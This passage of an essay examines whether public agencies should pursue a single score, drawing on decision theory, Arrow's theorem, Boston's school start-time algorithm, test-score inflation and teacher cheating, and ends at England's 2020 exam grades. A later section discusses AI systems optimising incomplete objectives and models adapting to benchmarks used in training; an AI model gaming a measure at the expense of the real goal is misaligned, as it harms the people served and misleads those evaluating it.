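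Economists often put a price on a risk of death by looking at what people will pay to reduce it. If 10,000 people would each pay £200 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. This figure measures only how people value small changes in risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for dying.

When the value of preventing a death is based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk, it depends on how much money they have. If people in a poorer group would each pay only £50 for a 1 in 10,000 reduction in their risk of death, this method values preventing a death among them at £500,000. A similar problem arose with how the Human Development Index valued years of life in Zimbabwe. When valuing prevented deaths, governments commonly avoid the problem by using one figure for everybody. That seems right to most people, but it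 is a decision about equality that can't be derived from spending data.

Not every reform forces a choice between public goals. Some improvements require very little sacrifice, as the title of Summers's article implies. Lund (2025), writing about water policy in California, complains that in most political discussion people assume that whatever helps others will hurt them, so they should get something in return. Lund would plot current performance against the Pareto frontier, for example with fish on one axis and money on the other. If current policy falls well short of the frontier, there is room for more of both, as there was in the New York bail simulation. The first premise, that public goals conflict, is therefore true of the best available options but not of every change an agency might make.

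### Do real choosers fit the theorems?

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, challenge the theorems by looking at how people behave. One of their examples updates a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. In the first choice, you can take $1 billion for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 billion, a 10% chance of $2 billion and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can take an 11% chance of $1 billion or a 10% chance of $2 billion.

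Most people take the certain billion in the first case and the 10% chance of $2 billion in the second. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the values of the two prizes, with nothing worth 0. The first choice implies $v_1 > 0.89v_1 + 0.10v_2$, so

$$0.11v_1 > 0.10v_2,$$

while the second implies $0.11v_1 < 0.10v_2$. No pair of values fits both. The culprit is independence.

Preferences can also be intransitive. Someone might compare universities on three criteria and find that Princeton beats Stanford on two of them, Stanford beats Yale on a different two, and Yale beats Princeton on another two. Kloumann and Tygert conclude that people have no complete, consistent order of preference for a formula to capture. They prefer to set boundaries that algorithms may not cross and to deal with problems quickly as they arise.

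This is good evidence against software that assumes people are calculating machines, but weaker evidence about how an agency ought to decide. People also make mistakes in long division, and an agency shouldn't copy those. Someone who prefers Stanford to Yale, Princeton to Stanford, and Yale to Princeton would pay a little for each swap and end up poorer, with the university they started with. A defender can say that the theorems describe an ideal that agencies should try to meet.

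Completeness is harder to defend as an ideal. A councillor who can't rank the playground and the fire station isn't contradicting herself. She can avoid a series of swaps that leaves her worse off by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up.

Without the completeness assumption, a consistent chooser's preferences can still be represented, but by a collection of utility functions instead of one. One option is better than another only when all the functions agree that it is. For example, office X was faster and office Y made fewer mistakes, and X scored higher overall when speed had more than about 44% of the weight. A manager who thinks any weight on speed between 35% and 55% is reasonable should conclude that neither office is better overall. She can still close one of them, but this range of weights doesn't determine which.

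The theorem becomes nearly empty if its defenders argue that the agency must close one office or the other, so its actions will be complete whatever its managers think. As Kloumann and Tygert point out in a footnote, anything at all maximises the function that equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else. A function worked out from a decision afterwards can't have been a reason for making it. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, make the related point that an analyst can present any decision as optimal by choosing the objective and limiting the options to suit.

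### From one chooser to a public

The theorems also assume a single chooser, but a public agency works for people who want different things. According to Laufer and colleagues, optimisation models tend to treat a decision as belonging to one agent, even in organisations where many people share it. *On values in fairness optimization with machine learning* likewise describes the usual practice as putting a decision-maker's preferences into a single performance metric.

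Suppose that three groups of equal size rank three designs for the benefits service.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Fast | Accurate | Cheap |
| Welfare advisers | Accurate | Cheap | Fast |
| Taxpayers | Cheap | Fast | Accurate |

Three groups can each have consistent preferences while their majority preferences form a cycle. For example, two of the three groups may prefer speed to accuracy, two may prefer accuracy to low cost, and two may prefer low cost to speed. No single score can match these majority preferences, because speed would have to score higher than accuracy, accuracy higher than low cost, and low cost higher than speed.

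The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He showed that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent public ranking can meet four conditions at once. The first is that the rule works whatever rankings people have. The second is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the public ranking places it higher. The third is that the public ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. The fourth is that no individual is a dictator, whose preferences always win.

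People sometimes read too much into the theorem. It applies to committees and parliaments as much as to software, so it is no reason to prefer officials to a formula. It also uses only people's rankings of the options, so a claimant facing eviction counts for no more than a taxpayer with a mild preference. A government that can compare how much each of them stands to lose has information that the theorem leaves out.

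In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about governments whose preferences, like those of their citizens, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If such a government is indifferent between two policies whenever every citizen is, its utility must be a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities. This supports defenders of a single objective, because it means that a government that is consistent and responds only to its citizens' preferences must behave as if it had one. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Each citizen's utility scale runs from 0 for that person's worst outcome to 1 for their best, and somebody has to decide how one person's 0.1 compares with another's. Wolfert's proposal to combine the preferences of everyone affected ran into the same problem.

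### Could AI do the weighing?

Farrell and Shalizi wrote partly in reply to *AGI, governments, and free societies* (2025), in which Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier discuss how artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at essentially any mental work) would affect bureaucracy. As Farrell and Shalizi quote them, AI agents could use dispassionate reasoning to "carefully weigh trade-offs across alternative choices", and would be more predictable than human officials. Bullock and his co-authors accept that there would be dangers, including systems that nobody can understand and a loss of individual liberty.

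The point about predictability is strong. Two claimants in the same position may now get different decisions because they had different caseworkers. An AI that treated them alike would be much closer to the consistent chooser described in the theorems than any ministry has been. It could also consider far more details of each case than a short formula does.

Farrell and Shalizi object that the available measures often match an agency's real goals badly. They also object that language models, though trained by optimisation, are not optimisers themselves, and their reasoning can become erratic. Better technology might deal with both problems. The remaining objection, that optimisation provides no objective way to weigh aims of different kinds, would apply to AI of any ability. Even a perfectly consistent system would need an exchange rate between those aims, which might come from a minister,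 its developers or its training text, and it would then apply that rate to the whole country.

They also doubt that AI will be systematically better than groups of people at making such trade-offs, and say that there is no general way to measure success at it. These claims are in some tension, because without such a measure nobody can show that officials balance conflicting aims better than AI either. The case for officials has to rest on something other than skill. One such argument, which seems better anyway, is that voters can remove the politicians who direct officials, and colleagues and citizens can argue with the officials themselves.

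### Do formulas hide values or expose them?

The fourth premise was that reporting only the score hides the value judgments behind it. Hatipoğlu, in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, extends this concern to the whole system. The Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm that flagged around 200,000 housing benefit claims for review, and two-thirds of the referrals it rated high-risk turned out to be legitimate. The threshold formula implies that reviewing that group makes sense only if missing an incorrect claim is at least twice as bad as disturbing someone whose claim is correct. This is a political judgment, but in Hatipoğlu's view the people affected see only a technical result. Hatipoğlu doubts that transparency is enough, because explaining how a model works doesn't settle how much weight efficiency should have against dignity.

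Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued nearly the opposite in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). When an official turns someone down, the reasons are in the official's head, and the official may not know them all. An algorithm's builders must choose an outcome, an objective and a set of data, and investigators can examine each choice. They can also change one fact about an applicant and run the program again, which nobody can do with a human official. RAND's *Algorithms Teach Us Why Equity Is Hard* (2022) agrees that the simple structure of algorithms has made it possible to study equity, and says that people must specify which type of equity they want.

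All this depends on access to the records, and Kleinberg and his co-authors say the law would have to require organisations to keep and produce them. The researchers who studied the tool that ranked patients by their medical costs had that kind of access, but outsiders rarely do.

The economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller argued in *Science* in 2020 that machine learning will push policy-makers to be explicit about trade-offs that politics has left vague, because someone has to specify what a system should optimise and explain it. This may be uncomfortable, because vagueness helps people agree. Parents and shopkeepers on a council can often support the same budget for different reasons, so long as nobody asks them how much fire protection they would give up for a playground. Sunstein himself has defended such "incompletely theorized agreements" in law. If an agency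 insists on a number, the debate might be more honest but end without an agreed budget.

Laufer and colleagues help explain why both sides have a case. They think values are most apparent in the objective function, but the same values can produce very different results depending on whether designers write them as the objective or as a constraint. In one of their examples, a city can let private companies run its transport for profit, provided they serve poor neighbourhoods to an agreed standard, or it can tell a public agency to provide as much access as its budget allows. Both arrangements include access and money, but the companies have no reason to go beyond the agreed minimum. A value left out altogether is even harder to detect, and nobody can tell from the formula whether the designers forgot it or dropped it on purpose.

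### Boston's school bells

In 2017 Boston tried to change its school start times with help from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. School districts often stagger start times so that the same bus can serve several schools. In *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain that each choice of times affects transport costs and must be reconciled with other objectives. There were about 1 followed by 120 zeroes possible timetables, according to press coverage collected by Best Practice AI, a site about business uses of AI.

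According to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), the district had announced that it wanted high school students to start later, because research links later starts to better health and results, and elementary schools to finish by 4 p.m. Any savings on transport would go back into the school system. The district also said it had spent 18 months consulting people and held 17 meetings.

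INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* describes a tool that could find timetables on the efficiency frontier, or Pareto frontier, using several criteria drawn from what the community had said. The MIT team did not simply take a crude average of these aims. The School Committee approved the new policy on 6 December, and the district then released the times for each school.

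#### Who gained and who lost

Boston's proposed school start times would have helped teenagers most. The share of older students starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to over 94%, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). But 84% of the city's 125 schools would have changed their start times, and many elementary schools would have started at least two hours earlier. Jamaica Plain News lists three such schools in one neighbourhood.

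Those schools would also have finished earlier, and parents complained that they would have to pay for more after-school care (GBH, *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times*, 2017). One mother, Sarena Nichol, told WHDH that it would have been hard to find a job that fitted around collecting her children.

Keeping the old start times would also favour some families over others. According to coverage collected by Best Practice AI, schools in whiter and better-off areas were more likely to have the times parents liked best.

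On 22 December, sixteen days after the vote, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan, writing that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". None of the priorities that the Mission Hill Gazette lists would have measured that disruption, because they describe a good timetable without regard to the one it replaces. An objective built on those priorities alone would score moving a school by two hours the same as moving it by ten minutes if the final timetables were equally good.

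#### Two readings

The modellers' side regards the work as a success that politics interrupted. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, says that the times were not put into effect "for a number of reasons", but that the project showed how an algorithm could help with a seemingly intractable policy problem. Slashdot gave much the same account more bluntly in its headline, "MIT's Elegant Schoolbus Algorithm Was No Match For Angry Parents".

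Opponents blamed the process. A column quoted on the website of the Boston parents' group QUEST says the trouble would not have happened if the district had engaged parents respectfully "instead of relying so heavily on a computer algorithm". Civil rights groups, including the Boston branch of the NAACP, rejected Chang's argument that the plan would serve racial equity. They may have had a point even if the plan distributed the popular times more evenly, since parents with fixed shifts and little money would find it hardest to cope with an early finish.

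The district's own survey had found that parents within every school wanted different times, so respectful engagement could not have produced a timetable that suited everyone. The algorithm seems to have done its task, since it found times that did very well on the aims the district had announced.

The Boston case gives some support to Coyle and Weller. The project drew attention to an unequal timetable that the city had inherited and seldom had to defend. Unlike a promise of "healthier start times", the plan was also specific enough for each family to see what it would lose. That openness partly caused the protest.

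But the openness came late. Seventeen meetings about principles don't seem to have shown families what they would have to give up under those principles, and some parents said they felt blindsided. City councillor Michelle Wu's office made a spreadsheet showing the change at each school. In September 2018, nine months after the plan was abandoned, the *Boston Globe* used the MIT team's data for an interactive article that let readers explore the trade-offs between policies. If the district had published something like it before the vote, parents could have argued about how early six-year-olds should finish school so that teenagers could sleep longer. They might still have rejected every timetable, but they would have understood the trade-offs.

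The same team's work on bus routes turned out differently. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that its routing algorithm cut the city's bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017 and that the district used it for two years in a row. Hardly anyone objects to fewer buses if children still get to school at the same time and the service is just as good. When people agree on the aim and on what must not get worse, a single objective can work well.

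### Restating the premises

The first premise should claim only that public goals conflict among the best available options, since a badly run service can often improve on several goals at once. The premise requires only that no common scale for these goals exists until somebody adopts one. It doesn't need the philosophers' claim that some aims are incommensurable, which may be true but is hard to prove. Market prices don't provide a common scale, because they depend on who has money, and Arrow's theorem rules out building one from citizens' rankings alone.

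The third premise, that exchange rates between aims are value judgments, holds but needs an addition. Economists can sometimes infer a person's exchange rates from that person's choices, but applying those rates to other people is a further judgment, and someone needs the authority to make it.

The fourth premise needs the most revision. A score reported on its own hides how much weight its designers gave each aim. A published formula can show those weights, and may reveal more than an official's unexplained decision would. But the formula won't show what its designers left out, and people may not understand what it means for them until they see the results for their own school or claim. The premise should therefore be that a score hides value judgments when an agency reports it without the formula, the separate results for each aim and the options it rejected.

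With these changes, the argument no longer implies that writing down one objective is always a mistake. A single formula can accurately record a decision the public has already made.

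## Teaching to the test

Even when a formula matches what the public wants, people may change how they work once their pay or jobs depend on it. The fifth premise is that pursuing a score damages what the score leaves out. The best evidence comes from schools, because American pupils take two kinds of test. Each state tests nearly all its pupils every year and may reward or punish schools for the results. The federal government runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils and has few consequences. If pupils are learning more, both sets of scores should rise.

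### Strathern, Goodhart and Campbell

In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. That version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it helps to tell students apart.

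The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point in 1975, when he worked at the Bank of England. He argued that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Goodhart was thinking of monetary policy. Economists had found stable relationships in past data, but Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that these depended on the policy in force at the time and might not survive a new one. Steele's example is a government that notices that births follow sales of wedding rings and restricts those sales to slow population growth. Couples would marry without rings, or have children without marrying.

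The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in a 1970s paper on evaluating government programmes. He proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more heavily officials rely on a number to make social decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to damage the very activity it should be tracking. One of his examples came from police departments under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes. Detectives offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglars probably hadn't committed. The false confessions made the figures wrong, and the lighter sentences made the justice system worse.

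Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He also thought that achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence.

Strathern and Goodhart describe a number that stops being informative. The fifth premise depends on Campbell's stronger claim that the work itself gets worse. Inflated test scores do not establish this, since a school could exaggerate its progress while its pupils learned as much as before.

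### A teacher with two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how a reward for one task can harm another even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose a teacher spends $e_1$ hours a week on skills that the state test covers and $e_2$ hours on things it doesn't, such as curiosity and long essays. The school can only see test scores, so it pays a bonus that works out at $\beta$ for each tested hour. In a simple version of the model, the teacher picks the hours that maximise

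$$\beta e_1 + m(e_1+e_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2k\,e_1e_2\right).$$

Here $m$ is the satisfaction the teacher gets from an hour of teaching anything. The last term is the strain of the work, and $k$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much time on one task makes time on the other harder to find. The teacher adds hours to each task until one more is no longer worth the strain, which gives

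$$\beta + m = e_1 + k e_2 \quad\text{and}\quad m = e_2 + k e_1.$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$e_1 = \frac{m}{1+k} + \frac{\beta}{1-k^2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{m}{1+k} - \frac{k\beta}{1-k^2}.$$

As the bonus grows, tested hours rise and untested hours fall. With $m = 15$ and $k = 0.5$, the hours are as follows.

| Bonus | Tested hours | Untested hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
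| 3 | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 |

The teacher works harder, and pupils may well be better off. They gain two tested hours for every untested hour they lose, so the bonus harms them only if an untested hour is worth more than twice as much to them as a tested one.

The bonus's effect on the untested task therefore depends on $k$. If $k$ is 0, the bonus takes nothing from that task. If $k$ is close to 1, nearly every extra tested hour comes out of an untested one, and a school day of fixed length pushes $k$ toward 1. Holmström and Milgrom also considered the extreme case in which the teacher cares only about total hours, not how they are divided. Even a tiny bonus then moves all the effort to the tested task. They concluded that an employer who needs both tasks done may do best to pay a fixed salary.

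Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, set out a general version with many tasks and apply it to AI benchmarks. Their version also includes chance. With a single task, the best weight to put on a measurement is

$$v^* = w \cdot \frac{x}{x + rs},$$

where $w$ is the value of the task to society, $x$ is how readily effort improves it, $s$ is the random variation in the measurement and $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk. If $rs$ equals $x$, the reward should be half of what the task is worth. An employer thus has a reason to keep a bonus small when the measurement is noisy, even if it leaves nothing out.

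### Four ways to raise a score

A school under pressure can raise its test scores by teaching pupils more. It can also take time from subjects that the state doesn't test. Teachers can coach pupils in the format of the test, for example by having them practise the kind of graph that always appears in it. Adults can also cheat by changing pupils' answers.

| Response | State test | National test in the same subject | Untested subjects |
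|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils learn more | Rises | Rises | Unchanged or better |
| The school narrows the syllabus | Rises | Rises | Worse |
| Teachers coach for the format | Rises | Barely changes | Worse if coaching takes their time |
| Adults cheat | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Comparing state test scores with NAEP scores can therefore expose coaching and cheating, but it can't distinguish between them. It also can't show that a school raised its mathematics scores by cutting science. Within a subject, teachers may skip topics that the state test rarely includes, and NAEP is more likely to detect that.

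### Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a demanding state test with rewards and sanctions for schools. In a 1998 RAND study, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the results with Kentucky's scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994, with no matching rise on NAEP. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the NAEP gain was only about a quarter as large and was similar to gains in other states. Officials had partly modelled the state test on NAEP, so differences in content are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

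Kentucky's teachers attributed the first gains in scores far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills, according to a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. Later results were more encouraging. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that the rise held up after a researcher allowed for pupils with disabilities whom the state had left out of the national test.

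Texas reported such large test-score gains in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected how schools judged teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) measured the gains in standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of pupils' scores. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

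Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, much more than pupils nationally, but they gained even more on the state test.

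Texas officials said the state was closing the gap between white and minority pupils. On NAEP, however, the gap between Black and white fourth-graders' reading scores had widened slightly, and by 1998 it was about twice the gap on the state test. Part of the difference between the tests might be because the state test was easy, since pupils who already get nearly everything right can't pull further ahead.

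Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on a different mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. When the researchers compared school averages instead, that correlation fell to 0.02, while correlations between the other tests rose. In this sample, then, the state mathematics score was nearly useless for predicting which schools did better on the other test. The researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions about Texas as a whole because the schools came from one part of the state and weren't a representative sample.

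Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that the paper appeared two weeks before a presidential election and seemed to contradict an earlier RAND study that praised Texas. The earlier team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and found that Texas did well on NAEP. Both studies could be right, because a state can have good schools and a test that exaggerates their progress.

#### A smaller gap today

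More recent data suggest that exaggeration is common but usually smaller than it was in Texas. *Two Watches*, a working paper by reardon, Ho and Min (2026), compared more than 600 two-year changes in state test scores from 2009 to 2024 with the changes on NAEP. On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores per two years, while earlier researchers had put the average at 0.08. The gap for white fourth-graders' reading in Texas was 0.18 over four years, or 0.09 per two years.

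The gap may partly reflect real progress in material that a state teaches but NAEP doesn't test. State scores are also still useful despite the bias. NAEP's samples are so small that its two-year changes are unreliable, and reardon and colleagues found that a statistically adjusted state trend can sometimes estimate the true change on NAEP better than NAEP's own result does.

### Cheating in Chicago

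*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that there is little evidence that teaching to the test inflates scores, and that researchers on coaching have wrongly ruled out deliberate cheating by educators. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average, whose name became a nickname for implausibly good state results in the 1980s.

In a 2003 study, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for such cheating in Chicago. A teacher who changes answers after the test may leave the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets. The class's scores will jump, then fall back the next year when the pupils have a different teacher. Jacob and Levitt searched for classes that showed both signs, and estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. Cheating became more common in low-scoring classrooms after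 the city raised the stakes in 1996.

To check the method, the city retested more than 100 classes under closer supervision in spring 2002. Scores fell steeply in the classes that the method had flagged. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains, so the method could separate cheats from good teachers.

Cheating at this rate probably explains only a small part of the gaps between tests. Nobody measured cheating in Texas the same way, but if 5% of classrooms there cheated, each would have had to raise its average by 3.6 standard deviations to account for a statewide gap of 0.18, which is hardly possible. Jacob and Levitt's figure is a minimum, so cheating could explain more of the gap than this, but coaching or differences in content must also have contributed.

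### Houston's teacher scores

Rating teachers on raw test results rewards those with well-off pupils, so some districts use *value-added* scores instead. A statistical model uses pupils' earlier results to predict how they will do, and the teacher is credited with the difference between their actual and predicted results. Houston's school district bought such a system from the software company SAS and used the scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss.

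The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go to trial. SAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so teachers could not check whether it had calculated their scores correctly. The district could not easily correct a mistake either, because changing one teacher's score could change everybody else's. The judge held that using scores teachers could not check might violate their right to a fair procedure before losing their jobs. But he rejected the claim that the system was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

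The case concerned secrecy and possible errors, and the court made no finding that the scores had changed how anyone taught. But gaming by one teacher can distort the next teacher's value-added score. Suppose a pupil's true level is 50 and a cheating teacher records it as 60. The next teacher raises the pupil to 55 and tests honestly. The records then show a five-point fall, which counts against the honest teacher.

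### Two teachers with the same average

An average can mislead even when nobody games the test. A teacher who is excellent at fractions and poor at geometry can have the same score as one with the opposite strengths. BFI's *Stop Using Test Scores to Measure Test Results* (2025), a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, summarises a study of how much information averaging loses. Jesse Bruhn and three other economists linked five million Texas pupils' answers to 1.31 billion test questions with the pupils' later lives.

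Researchers ranked teachers by average scores and again using the answers to individual questions, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.66. They also re-ranked 2,280 fourth-grade mathematics teachers separately in each content area. Many teachers with excellent averages had clear weaknesses, and many with poor averages had strengths that the average had hidden.

The researchers then asked which teachers were in the bottom 5% for their effect on pupils' lives. The two methods gave different answers 44.9% of the time when the outcome was graduation, and 51.6% when it was failing a class. The researchers estimated that a district that replaced the bottom 5% would get 21% more graduates from the policy if it grouped the questions by type instead of using average scores. Schools already collect these answers, so using them would cost little.

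This is strong evidence against averages but weaker evidence against scores in general. The improved method still produces one ranking, and somebody must decide whether to rank teachers by graduation, discipline or college attendance. The estimate also comes from a period when teachers' jobs did not depend on particular types of question. If they did, teachers would have a reason to coach pupils in those types, and the link with graduation might weaken, which was Goodhart's original point about policies based on past data.

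### When pressure helped

Tying consequences to test scores has also done some good. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every state to test pupils and to act against schools that fell short. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that had no such system before the law with states that did. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, nearly as much as small classes had raised reading scores in Tennessee. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, especially among low-achieving pupils, but none in fourth-grade reading.

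These were NAEP scores, so coaching for a state's own test is an unlikely explanation. But schools may have taken the time for extra mathematics from other subjects. When the Center on Education Policy surveyed school districts in 2007, 44% said they had cut elementary school time for subjects such as science, social studies and art, or for breaks. The average cut was nearly half an hour a day. A district might reasonably decide that the trade was worth it, but NAEP's mathematics scores can't show whether it was.

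David Deming and three colleagues avoided this limitation by looking at how pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s fared as adults. These schools were under the same testing system that Klein and colleagues criticised, in which the state rated each school partly on the share of pupils who passed. When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils scored better. They were also more likely to finish college later, and they earned more at age 25.

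Schools close to earning a higher rating instead placed more low-scoring pupils in special education, which kept those pupils' results out of the rating. Low-scoring pupils at these schools later got less education and earned considerably less. This is some of the best evidence for the fifth premise, because it shows harm to people and not only a misleading number. But the same rating system helped pupils in other schools, so pursuing a score doesn't inevitably cause harm. The effect depended largely on whether a school could reach the next rating more easily by teaching its weakest pupils or by excluding their results.

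### From teachers to software

Deep learning trains large neural networks to do better on a chosen measure. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out, that measure is by definition the target. The two-task model therefore applies to such software, with one important change.

Teachers usually care about their pupils, so even a teacher offered a large bonus for test scores spends some time on untested work. A model that predicts benefit errors has no such motive, so $m$ is zero in the equations and the untested task gets no effort unless it happens to help with the tested one. Work on one task sometimes does serve the other, as in the New York bail simulation, where choosing which defendants to release by their risk of missing court also reduced violent crime. Language models pick up many other behaviours, but these also come from what their developers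 trained them on.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) see a further difference in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. A teacher has to understand a test, work out how to exploit it and then do so, and people often stubbornly ignore even obvious ways to raise a score. When developers feed evaluation results into training, the model adapts without anyone having to understand the test or intend to game it.

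That argument applies only if test results influence training. Testing a finished risk model once doesn't change it, but a vendor that builds fifty versions and sells the one with the best test score is using the test to shape the product, much as developers of language models do with public benchmarks.

Staff who work with the software can also respond to performance measures the way teachers do. An agency that judges investigators by the share of flagged claims in which they find an error gives them a reason to record doubtful cases as errors. If data scientists train the next model on those records, it will learn to predict the investigators' exaggerations.

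### Optimising part of a list

An optimiser that has only an incomplete objective may pursue it much further than a person would. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when that leads to disaster. In its model, people care about $L$ features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. The value to people of a state $s$ is $U(s)$, which rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so the machine can reach only states for which $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every feature. Each feature has a minimum value.

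Suppose a school has ten hours to divide between tested and untested work, and the value to pupils is the square root of the tested hours plus the square root of the untested hours. Each extra hour of either kind of work is then worth less than the one before.

| Tested hours | Untested hours | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A machine that maximises tested hours helps pupils at first, because the school started with too few. But it keeps adding them until no untested hours are left, and pupils end up worse off than when it began. If the law guaranteed four untested hours, the machine would have to stop at a value of 4.45, and pupils would still have gained.

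The theorem covers any number of features. Pick any level of value $u$, however low, and any feature that the objective omits. If that feature's floor is low enough, a machine that fully optimises the objective will drive the value down to $u$ or below. This holds for every incomplete objective, provided that the set of states with

$$C(s) \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad U(s) \ge u$$

is compact for every $u$. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the condition. It would fail if better mathematics could make up for unlimited losses in everything else.

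The proof starts from the best score the machine can reach while the value to people stays at $u$ or above. Unless an omitted feature has hit its floor, the machine can cut it slightly more, which frees resources to raise the score again. The highest scores must therefore lie in states worth less than $u$. The condition is also necessary, because whenever it fails, a machine can pursue some incomplete objective forever without driving the value permanently below a certain level.

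Public agencies rarely meet all these conditions. They don't optimise without limit, and laws and budgets limit how far many outcomes can fall. The premise should therefore be that pursuing a score damages an omitted goal when the two compete for the same resources, nothing protects that goal, and the pursuit goes far enough. In the Texas high schools, pupils in special education did not count towards the rating, so nothing in the rating protected them.

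*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal is extreme. If very large gaps are fairly common, pushing the measure up can damage the goal, while in other cases the extra effort may only be useless. For example, prizes for the Chicago classes with the very largest gains would probably go to some teachers who cheated, even though most teachers were honest.

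An incomplete objective can still be safe for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the score also make people better off if the objective lists the features that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they require, and the machine wastes none. As those features improve, others become more important, so people have to change the list. The school in the example would have to change its list at five tested hours, while its test scores were still rising.

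## Public systems that caused harm in pursuit of a number

Pupils' results on one test can be checked against a second test to expose inflated scores, but few public agencies have a similar check, so critics of single scores often argue from scandals. Three of the best known are the grades that an algorithm gave English pupils in 2020, the fraud findings of Michigan's unemployment system, and Australia's Robodebt scheme. In each case a government pursued a number, or seemed to, and many people suffered. That doesn't show that pursuing the number caused the harm, because bad data, unlawful rules and poor appeals can hurt people in a programme with no target.

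Two questions help to separate these causes. The first is whether any harm would have remained if the agency had kept the number but fixed everything else, with accurate records, lawful rules and quick appeals. If so, that harm came *directly* from the number. The second is whether the agency would have fixed the records or kept the appeals if it had never pursued the number. If so, the number did harm *indirectly*, by giving the agency a reason to tolerate the faults.

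If a council pays its parking wardens by the ticket and its meters run fast, fixing the meters would prevent the tickets they cause, but not the tickets a keen warden gives to drivers who are ten seconds late. If the council left the meters alone because they brought in fines, the target also helped cause the tickets that resulted from the fast meters.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. The exams included A levels, which most candidates take in three subjects at 18 and which largely decide who goes to which university. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, that grades should follow "a similar profile to that in previous years", according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

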